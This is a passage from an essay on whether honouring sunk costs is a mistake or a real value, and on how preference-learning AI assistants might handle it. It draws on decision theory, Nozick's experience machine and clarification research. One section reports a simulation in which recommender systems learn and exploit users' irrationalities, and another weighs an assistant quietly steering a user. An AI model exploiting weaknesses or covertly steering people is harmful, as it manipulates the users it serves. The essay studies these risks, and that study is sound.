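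Thoma gives the best reply on the purifiers' behalf. She agrees that it is unrealistic to suppose people have a complete, consistent set of hidden preferences. But purifiers don't need one, because they can start from people's ends, such as eating well or saving money, and treat preferences between particular options as judgments about how to serve those ends. Such judgments can be wrong by the person's own standards. Thoma's example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie for a worse dessert, not knowing that mince pies contain no meat. We can call this a mistake without assuming an inner rational agent. Bernheim has since defended his method along these lines, using a test for mistakes based on whether people misunderstood their options. Sugden, replying to commentators on a later book, still maintains that most work in the field relies on the inner agent.

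Thoma thinks economists should leave the ranking open when people's ends are too vague to settle a choice. This keeps purification defensible but limits what it can correct. If the person on the course believes that attending will win back the 90, they have misunderstood their options, and an assistant can correct them. But if they know the money is gone and hate waste, avoiding waste may be one of their ends, in which case there is no error to correct.

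### What a machine does with a mistake

There is a further reason to identify these errors when an AI system learns from people, because the system acts on what it learns. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. For example, someone who prices a box higher after assembling it does little harm, but a shopping system that recorded the labour as something this person values could start adding assembly steps to everything it sold them.

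Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from a fresh set of 1,000. Each video has five features that users can enjoy, such as its genre and story, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching tastes and five matching weaknesses. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

$$P(\text{watch}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2},$$

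where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit from watching is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$, compared with zero for doing something else. The tricks affect whether people watch but not how much they benefit.

Suppose one video suits the user's tastes well ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$), but its tricks mostly fail ($\Delta_p^2 = 0.6$). The user has a 52% chance of finishing it and gains 5 if they do. Another video suits them less well ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$), but its tricks work ($\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$). The user has a 78% chance of finishing that one and loses 5 if they do. A system that maximizes completed views will recommend the second video.

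Gorman and Armstrong compared five systems on 150 simulated users. Four of them recommended whatever the user seemed most likely to finish, and learned from what the user watched. One of these started with no information about the user, one with the user's tastes, one with the user's weaknesses, and one with both. The fifth system was given the user's tastes and recommended the closest match.

The system that had information on both users' tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, and left them worse off by about 2.4 on average. The system that only matched tastes got users to finish about 46%, but left them better off by about 3. The other three systems also left users worse off. The one that began with tastes did the least harm, but became more harmful as it learned the user's weaknesses. The one that began with weaknesses was most harmful at the start and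 became less so as it learned what the user liked.

These results depend on Gorman and Armstrong's decision to class five features as weaknesses and give them no value to the user. The simulation therefore shows the harm in treating weaknesses as preferences, but not whether a dislike of waste is a weakness or a preference. The opposite mistake would also do harm, because a system that treated a real preference as a weakness would stop trying to satisfy it.

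Gorman and Armstrong also cite a field experiment in which people clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks would have kept giving them the same kind of unhelpful results. The error is easy to identify in this case because people search to find something.

Their main conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants assistants to correct people. They hold that an AI system is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their values, however powerful it is. A system that knows only people's weaknesses can only exploit them, whereas it would have to offer them something worth having if it knew only what they value. They therefore recommend that systems learn values directly, instead of learning biases and using them to infer values from behaviour.

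Correcting for sunk costs usually means working back in that way. To subtract the effect of the 90 already spent from someone's choices, an assistant needs an estimate of their λ. With the same estimate, the boat builder could work out that this owner will pay as much as 120 to finish a boat worth 100 to them, and set the price accordingly.

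## The case for treating these preferences as values

A defender of the value reading can accept the bygones principle and still deny that the person who paid for the evening course and the raffle winner face identical futures. If both drop out, they end up with the same money and the same free evenings, but one will have wasted 90 and the other a free ticket. People can care about that difference in what they have done.

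### What an outcome includes

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes between a culmination outcome, which is only the end result, and a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how that result came about, including who chose it and what else was on offer. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted to sit in it if the host insisted, but takes a worse one when left to choose. The guest can consistently want to be given the best chair but not to grab it, because these are different comprehensive outcomes. The two preferences seem contradictory only if we ignore how the guest came to have the chair.

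The course works the same way. If wasting the 90 makes quitting 30 worse for the person, as in the earlier example, the four comprehensive outcomes are worth the following, leaving aside the 90 that each of the two has lost either way:

| | Finishes | Quits |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the course | −20 | −30 |
| Won a place | −20 | 0 |

One ranking covers all four outcomes, with winning and quitting at the top and paying and quitting at the bottom. Someone with this ranking finishes after paying and quits after winning, taking the better available outcome each time. Their preference seemed to reverse only because we used "quit" for two different outcomes. Someone who always picks the outcome with the higher number can't have circular preferences, because if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C.

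Describing outcomes more fully can also make preferences that look circular consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. His preferences are circular if staying at home counts as a single outcome. If we separate staying at home as a coward from staying at home without cowardice, he has a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home as a coward.

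The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains how the same approach resolves a well-known puzzle about gambling. Many people prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Imagine each option as 100 lottery tickets. In both choices, 66 of the tickets pay the same whichever option the person picks, and the other 34 offer the same trade, so standard theory requires people to choose the same way both times. But winning nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a certain 2,400, because they regret their choice. If we count that regret as part of the outcome, the two preferences are consistent.

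### The trouble with describing outcomes freely

This defence may also excuse preferences that are merely confused. Filipović imagines Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Herb seems confused, but he can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" and "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" are different outcomes, in which case his preferences are no longer circular.

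Anyone can use Herb's trick. The professor who paid a dean 60 dollars to swap contracts and ended up with the original one could say that a full professorship is a different job when the alternative is an associate professorship. The professor's preferences would then be consistent, but the professor would still be 60 dollars poorer. If people can count any difference as part of an outcome, no preferences will break the rule against circular preferences.

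Some theorists use decision theory only to describe what someone wants, and give up on using it to find mistakes. Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) instead limits how outcomes can be described. It treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. For Broome, this depends on whether the difference makes one outcome better or worse. If staying at home really would be cowardly, that makes it worse, so Maurice may treat it as a different outcome from staying at home when it isn't cowardly. An investor who cares only about returns has no such reason to treat Fiat shares as a different outcome depending on what else was for sale.

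Under Broome's rule, the person on the course is consistent only if it is rational to mind having wasted 90. Kauppinen objected that using an unwanted ticket can't improve the investment. Someone who hates waste could reply that they were never trying to improve it. They don't want to be wasteful, much as Maurice doesn't want to be a coward. So we have to decide whether minding waste is more like minding cowardice or more like Herb's feelings about Fiat. Decision theory can't settle that, because what is worth caring about is an ethical question.

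Broome's rule can also be hard to apply. In a variation that Filipović discusses, Maurice would feel silly, rather than cowardly, if he turned down a trip to see mountains and then spent the evening at home watching a documentary about them. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to know whether it makes the outcome worse in a way that counts, which is very close to asking whether Maurice's preference is rational in the first place.

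James Dreier suggested a test that avoids ethics by asking about a choice that can't actually arise. For instance, we could ask Maurice whether he would prefer home to mountaineering if he could turn down the mountain without being a coward. His ranking commits him to saying yes, and if he says no, he is inconsistent after all. An assistant could similarly ask, "If you could drop the course without wasting anything, would you?" Someone who is finishing only to avoid waste should say yes. But as Filipović points out, Herb can pass Dreier's test too, by reporting hypothetical preferences that match his odd feelings. The test can detect an explanation that doesn't fit the person's other preferences, but it can't show that the concern behind the explanation makes sense.

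Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that there is no problem for decision theory to solve, because the theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the person. On this view, whether that description is legitimate is a question for a separate theory. Filipović replies that the alternatives are very relevant to Herb, so his description would be legitimate unless the separate theory excluded it. Almost any pattern of choice is rational if the person alone decides what is relevant, so avoiding that result requires someone else to judge which concerns are reasonable. Filipović would rather give up on redescribing outcomes and accept that rules such as the one against circular preferences apply only in some areas of life.

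An assistant therefore can't show that the person on the course is right by making their preferences consistent, just as it couldn't use a money pump to show that they were wrong. It needs a reason to think that the history matters, and Robert Nozick offered two.

### Justice and how things came about

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick distinguished historical principles of justice from principles that look only at the current distribution. Under a historical principle, whether someone is entitled to what they have depends on how they got it. Nozick pointed out that when we judge whether it is just for prisoners to have so little, we also consider what they did. Likewise, two people may have identical bicycles, but if one of them stole theirs, they should give it back.

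Nozick used this idea to attack redistributive taxation, but you don't have to agree with him about taxes to think that a thief should return a stolen bicycle. Discouraging future theft is part of the reason we make thieves return things, and a defender of the bygones principle might say it is the only reason. But most people would still think the bicycle belonged to its owner if the thief were dying and nobody else would ever find out about the theft.

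If so, caring about the past isn't always a mistake. This argument helps most with a rigged draw, where the loser can say that the winner has no right to the prize. It helps much less with the mug, because owning a mug gives someone the right to keep it but doesn't explain why they should value it at 7 instead of 3. It also helps less with the person on the course, who owes nobody their attendance. Nozick also doubted that work alone creates a claim. He asked whether pouring his can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste the juice.

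### The experience machine

Nozick's other argument is about what people want from their own lives. Suppose a machine could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would forget you had plugged in, so everything would seem real. In the 1974 version you plug in for two years, and in a 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, for the rest of your life. Nozick thought we would refuse, partly because we want to do certain things and not just feel as if we were doing them.

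Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) chose reality when given Nozick's scenario. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) reports that 71% did so when given a shorter version.

People's reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine suggests that they want something besides good feelings. It is only indirect evidence that they value history, because plugging in also changes the future. A closer test would involve two people who both remember writing the same poem. One really wrote it, while the other was in the machine at the time and has since come out. If they care which of them they are, they care about the past itself.

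Even this is disputed, because some people refuse the experience machine for reasons that the scenario is supposed to rule out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who chose reality in Weijers's study rejected part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families, although Nozick specified that everyone else could plug in too. Guido Löhr found similar problems among 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did, so training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent them.

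Another explanation is that people prefer the life they already have. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (de Brigard, 2010) tested this by reversing the scenario. Students imagined that they had been in a machine all along and were offered the chance to leave. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, most should want to get out. But in a version that emphasised the life they were used to, 59% chose to stay. Basil Smith later used a similar scenario with a more varied group from two countries, and 71% chose to stay. De Brigard concluded that status quo bias explains the reactions to both the original scenario and the reversed one, so Nozick's case is not evidence that people value contact with reality. He defends the same view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

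In a more dramatic and often-cited result, only 13% chose reality. But Weijers notes that this figure comes from 3 of 24 students, in a version where the person was really a prisoner in a maximum-security prison. Someone can value reality a great deal and still not want to return to prison.

Weijers tried to measure how much each distortion mattered. Removing distracting details from Nozick's scenario lowered the share choosing reality by 16 percentage points. Asking students to choose for a stranger lowered it by another 12. It fell 12 more when the stranger had already spent half their life in the machine, so that neither option was the status quo. In this last version, 55% thought the stranger should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that it gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes.

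That is a problem for Nozick's argument, which needs contact with reality to be valuable in general. A preference learner only has to find out what a particular person wants. In Weijers's least biased version of the story, a little under half the students still thought a stranger should give up a more enjoyable life for a real one. Some of them may have misunderstood it, but an assistant that assumed nobody cares about really having done things would probably be wrong about many people.

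The status quo explanation also assumes part of what is in dispute. Weijers defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for things to stay the same. The experiments show that people's choices depend on which life they have been living, but they don't show that this is inappropriate. Someone who won't leave the machine may be attached to the only home and friends they have ever known, which is also a history-dependent preference. De Brigard's results may weaken the evidence that people care whether their past was real, but they do so by suggesting that people care about having lived it.

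Hindriks and Douven found that people also react to the machine itself. When they replaced it with a pill, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. But the pill changes how people feel about the world without cutting them off from it, so someone who valued real achievements could take the pill and keep achieving things.

More recent versions remove the choice to plug in and compare two lives that feel the same, one real and one in a machine. This is closer to what we need, because neither life is more enjoyable and the main difference is what the person actually did. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) found that over 90% of people thought a stranger should choose the real life, but he didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good. Since the lives feel the same, anyone who even slightly suspects that reality matters has a reason to choose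 the real one. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that the person in the real life helps others, so people may be judging which life is morally better instead of which is better for the person living it.

### Learning what someone wants from a whole history

If history is part of what people want, an assistant has to be able to represent it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give two examples of preferences that ordinary step-by-step rewards can't easily express: wanting to keep a promise and wanting one's life to make sense as a story. A reward function over whole histories can express both, but it is much harder to learn.

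Part of the difficulty is the number of possible histories. Suppose someone can be in any of 10 situations in each week of a 12-week course. A reward that depends only on the current situation needs 10 numbers, but one that depends on the whole history can need a separate number for each of the $10^{12}$ (one trillion) possible sequences.

The other difficulty, raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, is that empty explanations fit behaviour perfectly. Rewards over whole histories make this worse. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. They may like apples more than oranges, or they may want only that exact sequence of purchases. Only the first explanation helps the assistant decide what to buy next week. With the second, the learner performs Herb's trick on the person's behalf. Because people never have exactly the same history twice, a learner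 that treats every history as unique can't apply anything it has learned to their next decision.

The solution is a running memory like the one Early and colleagues used, limited to the parts of the past that matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend tools such as reward machines, in which the memory is always in one of a few conditions. For the course, a designer could use four conditions, based on whether the person has paid nothing, a little, a fair amount or a lot. With 10 situations, the learner would then have 40 numbers to learn instead of a trillion. It could also apply what it learns about one course to a concert ticket or a gym membership.

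Haskell shows how to make the best choice of these conditions in theory, by finding the smallest memory that captures everything in the past that the person cares about. Two histories can share an entry if they lead to the same present situation, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any next step. Paying 90 by card and paying 90 in cash would presumably share an entry, while paying 40 and paying 90 might not. But Haskell starts from a complete set of preferences, which the learner is still trying to find out.

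So in practice the designer has to guess which parts of the past might matter. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a framework, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that would at least make the guess explicit. It represents each option by its properties, including properties of the context of the choice, and lets a theorist state which properties may count as reasons. A designer who agreed with Broome and used this framework would have to state whether waste may count as a reason.

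A bad guess could be hard to notice. Suppose the learner records only what people have paid, but the person is finishing the course because they promised their daughter they would. The learner attributes their attendance every Tuesday to the 90 they paid. If they later make the same promise about a free course, it will predict that they will quit.

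## The case for staying uncertain and asking

An assistant might think someone is attending because they paid 90, when the real reason is a promise to their daughter. It could discover its mistake by asking. People who believe assistants should stay uncertain and ask disagree about how an assistant should handle its uncertainty. It could put a probability on each interpretation and pick the action with the best expected result. It could aim for a course of events the person will later endorse. Or it could stop treating preferences as the target and follow the norms of a good assistant.

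### Putting a probability on each reading

In the version of the course example where having paid 90 makes quitting feel like a loss of 45, quitting gains the person 20 on the error reading and costs them 25 on the value reading. Let $p$ be the probability of the value reading. Steering the person to quit then gains them, on average,

$$20(1-p) - 25p = 20 - 45p,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is below 4/9, or about 0.44. The threshold is below one half because wrongly getting someone to quit costs slightly more than wrongly letting them finish. At even odds, steering loses 2.5 on average, so the assistant should leave the plan alone.

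The assistant would do better still to learn first whether the preference reflects an error or a value. Half the time it would find an error and gain the person 20, and otherwise it would find a value and change nothing. The average gain is 10, so asking is worthwhile if the burden on the person is less than 10. Decision theorists call this average gain the expected value of perfect information.

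| Probability of the value reading | Best action without asking | Worth of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Steer towards quitting | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | Steer towards quitting | 7.5 |
| 4/9 | Either | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | Let them finish | 10 |
| 0.9 | Let them finish | 2 |

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide whether to ask in much the same way, asking when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do with full information.

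A question can reduce uncertainty and still not be worth asking if the answer, such as whether money came from savings or salary, would not change what the assistant does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that takes this into account. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and works out the best action after each one. It asks only if the expected benefit, minus a penalty for the effort of reading and replying, is greater than that of acting immediately.

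Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the unstated preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 percentage points.

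The simulated users in these tests knew what they wanted. Someone who wants non-dairy milk can say so. The person on the course can also say that they want to finish, but they may not know whether wanting it is a mistake. *CAPTURE* (2026), which deals with distinguishing real changes in a user's preferences from tampering with an assistant's memory, gives each question a fixed penalty and a fixed chance $q$ of a wrong answer. In the course example at even odds, following such an answer is worth $10 - 22.5q$ on average, or 5.5 if one answer in five is wrong.

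*CAPTURE* assumes that both kinds of wrong answer are equally likely, which seems doubtful for sunk costs. Someone who is confused may defend the confusion as a principle, and the assistant then lets them finish, as it would have without asking. But someone who sincerely hates waste may be embarrassed and call that preference silly, and the assistant then talks them into a loss of 25. A teasing question could therefore do more harm than not asking.

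It is also hard to know how to set $p$. Attendance records can't change it, so a designer who starts at 0.4 will steer every such user towards quitting, while one who starts at 0.5 will let them all finish. What people say can change $p$, but only if the designer assumes something about how confused people and sincere people tend to talk.

### Costs that may not count

Economists call this kind of uncertainty normative ambiguity. *Rationalizations and Mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives the example of low-income families who don't move to a much better neighbourhood that they could afford. An economist can describe them as acting as if moving had large drawbacks. Some of the drawbacks are surely real, since moving uproots a family from its community, but some of the families' reluctance may be procrastination. The difference matters for deciding whether to subsidise moving, though not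 for predicting who will move.

*Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) presents a formal model in which people act as if rejecting the default option costs them $\gamma$, but only a share $\pi$ of this cost affects their welfare. If the cost is the real effort of choosing, $\pi$ is 1. If people merely forgot that they had a choice, $\pi$ is 0. Goldin and Reck describe the right value of $\pi$ for the endowment effect as controversial.

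For the course, $\gamma$ is 45, and quitting changes the person's welfare by $20 - 45\pi$. This is the earlier formula with $\pi$ in place of $p$, so the threshold is still 4/9, but $\pi$ is a share rather than a probability. The person may really mind wasting the 90, but only half as much as their behaviour suggests, in which case quitting would leave them 2.5 worse off. An assistant that knew this would gain nothing by asking, whereas one that thought error and value equally likely would expect to gain 10. Much of the case for asking therefore depends on each person's preference being mostly error or mostly value.

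Goldin and Reck applied their model to an American firm's retirement plan. If less than 8% of the apparent cost of rejecting the default counts towards welfare (about 160 dollars for the median employee), the firm should make every employee choose a contribution rate. If more of it counts, the firm should set the default that the fewest employees would reject. They also proved that making everyone choose is the worst possible policy when enough of the cost counts. An assistant that won't act until the user answers is also making them choose, so asking is not a neutral option.

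Some decisions don't require settling whether a preference is real or a bias. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, studied German workers, many of whom retire exactly at the official "normal" age even when they have no financial reason to. In the simplest version of their model, working past that age feels like losing leisure, and raising the normal age by a year improves welfare whether or not that feeling is a bias. If it is a bias, workers retire closer to the age that would suit them best, and if it is a real preference, they feel less of a loss. By contrast, a large subsidy for retiring later helps if the feeling is a bias but can do harm if it is a preference.

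An assistant could look for options of the first kind. Suppose the college lets the person give their place to a friend. Quitting still gains 20 on the error reading. It is also better on the value reading if the gift removes more than 25 of the 45, since the 90 no longer goes entirely to waste.

The assistant could also try to change the feeling, perhaps by describing the 90 as what they spent to find out that the subject isn't for them. The retirement example gives a reason for caution. Taken literally, the simplest version of Reck and Seibold's model implies that the government should set the normal retirement age as high as possible, so that everyone feels they retired early. Reck and Seibold give several reasons not to go that far, including that workers may also compare their income with a reference point. Even when such a change makes someone feel better, it works by changing what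 they mind, and the assistant can't determine when that is acceptable by assigning a probability to each reading.

### Judging by what the person later endorses

The second approach deals with changing preferences directly. It relies on reflective endorsement, meaning a person's approval of their own preference after seeing the relevant facts and arguments. Kanwal and Tran turn this into a constraint on what an AI system may do. Let $\tau$ be the whole course of events, including any changes in the person, and let $\theta_T$ be the person's preferences at a later time $T$. The system's conduct is acceptable only if

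$$D(\tau;\theta_T) \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ measures the person's dissatisfaction when they look back and $\varepsilon$ is the amount we are willing to tolerate. $D$ is high if they would then prefer some change to what happened that was readily available.

Suppose the person quits the course in March. In April they still wince about the 90, so the decision fails the test. By September they are glad to have had the evenings, so it passes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on the date. They use a single date for simplicity and mention judging over a longer period as an alternative. Experiments on reconsidering can show whether a preference survives reflection, but not which date should count.

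This approach has an advantage if people partly form their preferences by acting and answering questions, as Kanwal and Tran believe. Someone who has never considered why they hate waste may not have a settled view yet. In that case $p$ would not be the probability of anything, but we could still ask what they will come to think.

An assistant can influence what users come to think, so two assistants that encourage opposite choices could both pass a test based on users' later views. One might spend the term explaining why sunk costs shouldn't affect decisions and end up with a user who is grateful to have quit, while the other might praise perseverance and end up with a user who is proud to have finished.

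Kanwal and Tran therefore limit how much a system may change someone. They compare the preferences the person is expected to have at each time with those they would have had under some baseline, and call the distance between the two $\Delta_t$. The limits apply to the total and to each step:

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \leq B, \qquad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max}.$$

They add that a system should not worsen factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, and may help reduce those errors. This applies to factual errors, not moral disagreements, so it wouldn't justify treating a dislike of waste as an error.

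The limits are useful only if the baseline is well chosen. Any successful argument for quitting counts toward the limits if we compare the assistant with no advice at all, but not if we compare it with a sensible friend who would have made the same argument. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education, and concede that a baseline of no intervention suits addiction badly, because leaving the person's preferences alone may preserve the harm. They leave the baseline, the tolerances and the measure of dissatisfaction for others to specify, so an assistant can't yet use their constraint to decide what to do about Tuesday.

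Kanwal and Tran discuss a more cautious rule, proposed by Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which an action is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. This avoids having to choose among those preferences. Doing nothing always passes this test, but often few other actions would.

### Acting as a good assistant would

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that later preferences deserve special authority. When someone changes their mind because they learned a fact, their later view is better informed. But people also change by drifting, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by going through something that transforms them. For example, someone who hated waste at 25 may stop minding it by 50 without having learned anything new about it.

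Their alternative is to align general-purpose assistants with the norms of an assistant's role. They argue that current training already does something like this, because raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless and truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy the result. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one part of life carries over to another. It accepts that some choices are hard and doesn't pretend to know the best option. It helps people make their own informed choices and lets their values change without manipulating them.

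For the course, these norms would favour scheduling the class for Tuesday, because the person asked for that and it is their evening. The assistant could mention once that the 90 is gone either way, and offer to talk through the decision if the person seems torn. It would not leave Tuesday free and hope they didn't notice.

This approach differs most from the first when the evidence of error is strong. At $p = 0.1$, steering the person to quit is worth 15.5 on average, so under the first approach the assistant should do it, quietly if that works best. A defender of the calculation could reply that it omits people's resentment at being steered. Subtracting 5 for resentment would lower the threshold from 4/9 to 1/3, and subtracting 20 would rule out steering altogether. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make respect for autonomy part of the assistant's role, so it doesn't need to estimate resentment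 before leaving the decision to the person.

Their norms are vague, however. An assistant should inform people and respect their autonomy, but it is unclear whether a second reminder about the 90 would be informing or nagging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide what the norms are. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of teaching slides, is a little more specific. It recommends respecting people's preferences about their own outcomes by default, and overriding preferences in cases such as severe harm to others or preferences formed in poor conditions, like fatigue or manipulation. Finishing a dull course harms nobody else. But if having just lost 90 counts as a poor condition for forming a preference, the assistant could still treat the preference as an error, and whether it should is the original question.

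### The burden of being asked

People don't want an assistant that asks about every half-read book. The first approach handles this best because it weighs the burden of each question against its benefit. Suppose the mug owner who wants 7 receives an offer of 5. Selling gains them 2 if the mug is really worth 3 to them and loses them 2 if it is worth 7. If both are equally likely, finding out the mug's real value to them is worth only 1 on average, so the assistant should probably not ask.

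An assistant can also act first and let the user correct it. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made corrections easy, their assistant asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall. This lets users fix the assistant's misunderstandings, but not their own errors that they don't recognise. Someone who is finishing the course out of confusion will be satisfied when they see the class in their calendar.

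An assistant can also reduce the burden by asking one general question that covers many decisions, such as whether the person wants to be reminded, whenever a purchase disappoints them, that the money is gone. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about carrying preferences from one context to another, and someone who hates wasting food may not care about wasting concert tickets.

Asking questions can also make people more likely to accept a faulty recommendation. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. Two of the three recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing an installation in two weeks when the person needed it within one. People who had answered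 questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%.

Part of that gap may be reasonable, because the recommendations after questions matched people's stated preferences, while the other group got random preferences. Comparing only people who answered questions avoids this problem. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault was in something the questions had covered, but 43% when it was elsewhere. Being asked about a topic seems to make people check that part of the answer less carefully. After a thoughtful exchange about the 90, the person on the course might not notice that the assistant had misread the refund terms.

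The people the assistant questioned were also more satisfied with it. This is a problem for the second approach if a designer uses satisfaction to measure endorsement, because users who feel understood may approve of a bad plan.

### Wording, and people who don't answer

Kanwal and Tran cite a well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. The wording of questions about the course can similarly influence the answers. If confused people and sincere ones are equally likely to say yes to "Are you only going because you paid?", a yes should not change $p$. An assistant using the first approach would therefore need to know how each wording affects each kind of person, and nobody knows this for most questions.

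Kanwal and Tran treat wording as an influence on the person, so their limits already cover it if someone can measure the effect. A good assistant in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense would try to ask evenly, perhaps by saying that the money is gone and that some people still care about finishing what they paid for. Even this may give the person a thought they hadn't had. If they form their view while answering, the second and third approaches can accept it as theirs, as long as the assistant didn't manipulate them into it. In that case, the view that the first approach was meant to estimate didn't exist before the question.

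Some people will ignore the question, and the assistant must still decide what to schedule for Tuesday. The first approach keeps the class at $p = 0.5$ and removes it at $p = 0.4$, although the expected gain over the opposite choice is only 2.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. Kanwal and Tran want a system that is unsure of someone's preferences to keep that person's options open. That favours keeping the class for now, because the person can attend this week and quit next week but may not be able to undo a cancellation. The natural default for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant is the person's request.

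The default is harder to choose when there is no request, as when an assistant fills in a calendar for the coming term. Goldin and Reck's results support choosing the option that the fewest people would reject, provided that the effort of changing it really does leave people worse off. For people enrolled on an evening course, that probably means putting the class in the calendar. If most of them would leave it there only because they forgot to think about it, the assistant should make them choose.

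## Is honouring sunk costs a mistake?

An assistant that assigns a probability to each reading should adjust those probabilities from case to case. People let past payments, work and sacrifices influence them in very different situations, and the reasons philosophers and economists have offered for doing so fit some situations much better than others.

### What the experiments rule out

Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski weekend in Michigan, and later a $50 ticket for one in Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and they couldn't sell or return either ticket. Thirty-three students chose Michigan. A liking for Michigan can't easily explain this, since they had been told to assume they would enjoy Wisconsin more. But the tickets were imaginary, and people may be poor judges of what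 they would do with real ones.

Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment at a university theatre. They randomly charged the first 60 season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8, and collected the stubs after each play. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who paid $13 and 3.29 for those who paid $8. Because the prices were random, keener theatregoers' willingness to pay more can't explain the difference.

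The result is fragile, though. It comes from 54 people, after Arkes and Blumer dropped six who had bought tickets as couples. They used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Neither comparison would have reached the usual threshold for significance on a two-tailed test. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. According to Nautilus, a large consortium of researchers has since replicated the sunk cost effect, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on this study alone.

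*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports a cleaner test with real money. Online participants had 60 seconds to count letters in each of several passages of Latin words. The 268 who did well enough earned a lottery with a 10% chance of paying $10. They then got an unexpected offer to swap it for one with a 20% chance of paying $10. The second lottery is better whatever a person's attitude to risk, yet 23% kept the first.

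Another 197 people received the worse lottery without working for it, and 7% of them kept it. A further 25 people simply chose between the two lotteries, and all of them took the better one. Ownership alone therefore explains only about a third of the effect, and confusion about the lotteries probably explains very little. (With only 25 people, though, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no confusion even if 11% of people misread the lotteries.) Pride in doing well doesn't seem to explain it either, because people with higher scores on the letter task were slightly less likely to keep the lottery they had earned.

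All these people had borne the cost themselves. Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, found the same pattern when someone else had borne it, in eight experiments with 6,076 participants. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes one scenario, in which you are at a potluck and full after two bites of a rich slice of cake. Either you or a friend bought the cake, for $15 at a local bakery or for $60 at one 45 minutes away. People were more likely to finish the slice if the cake had cost more, even when the friend had paid.

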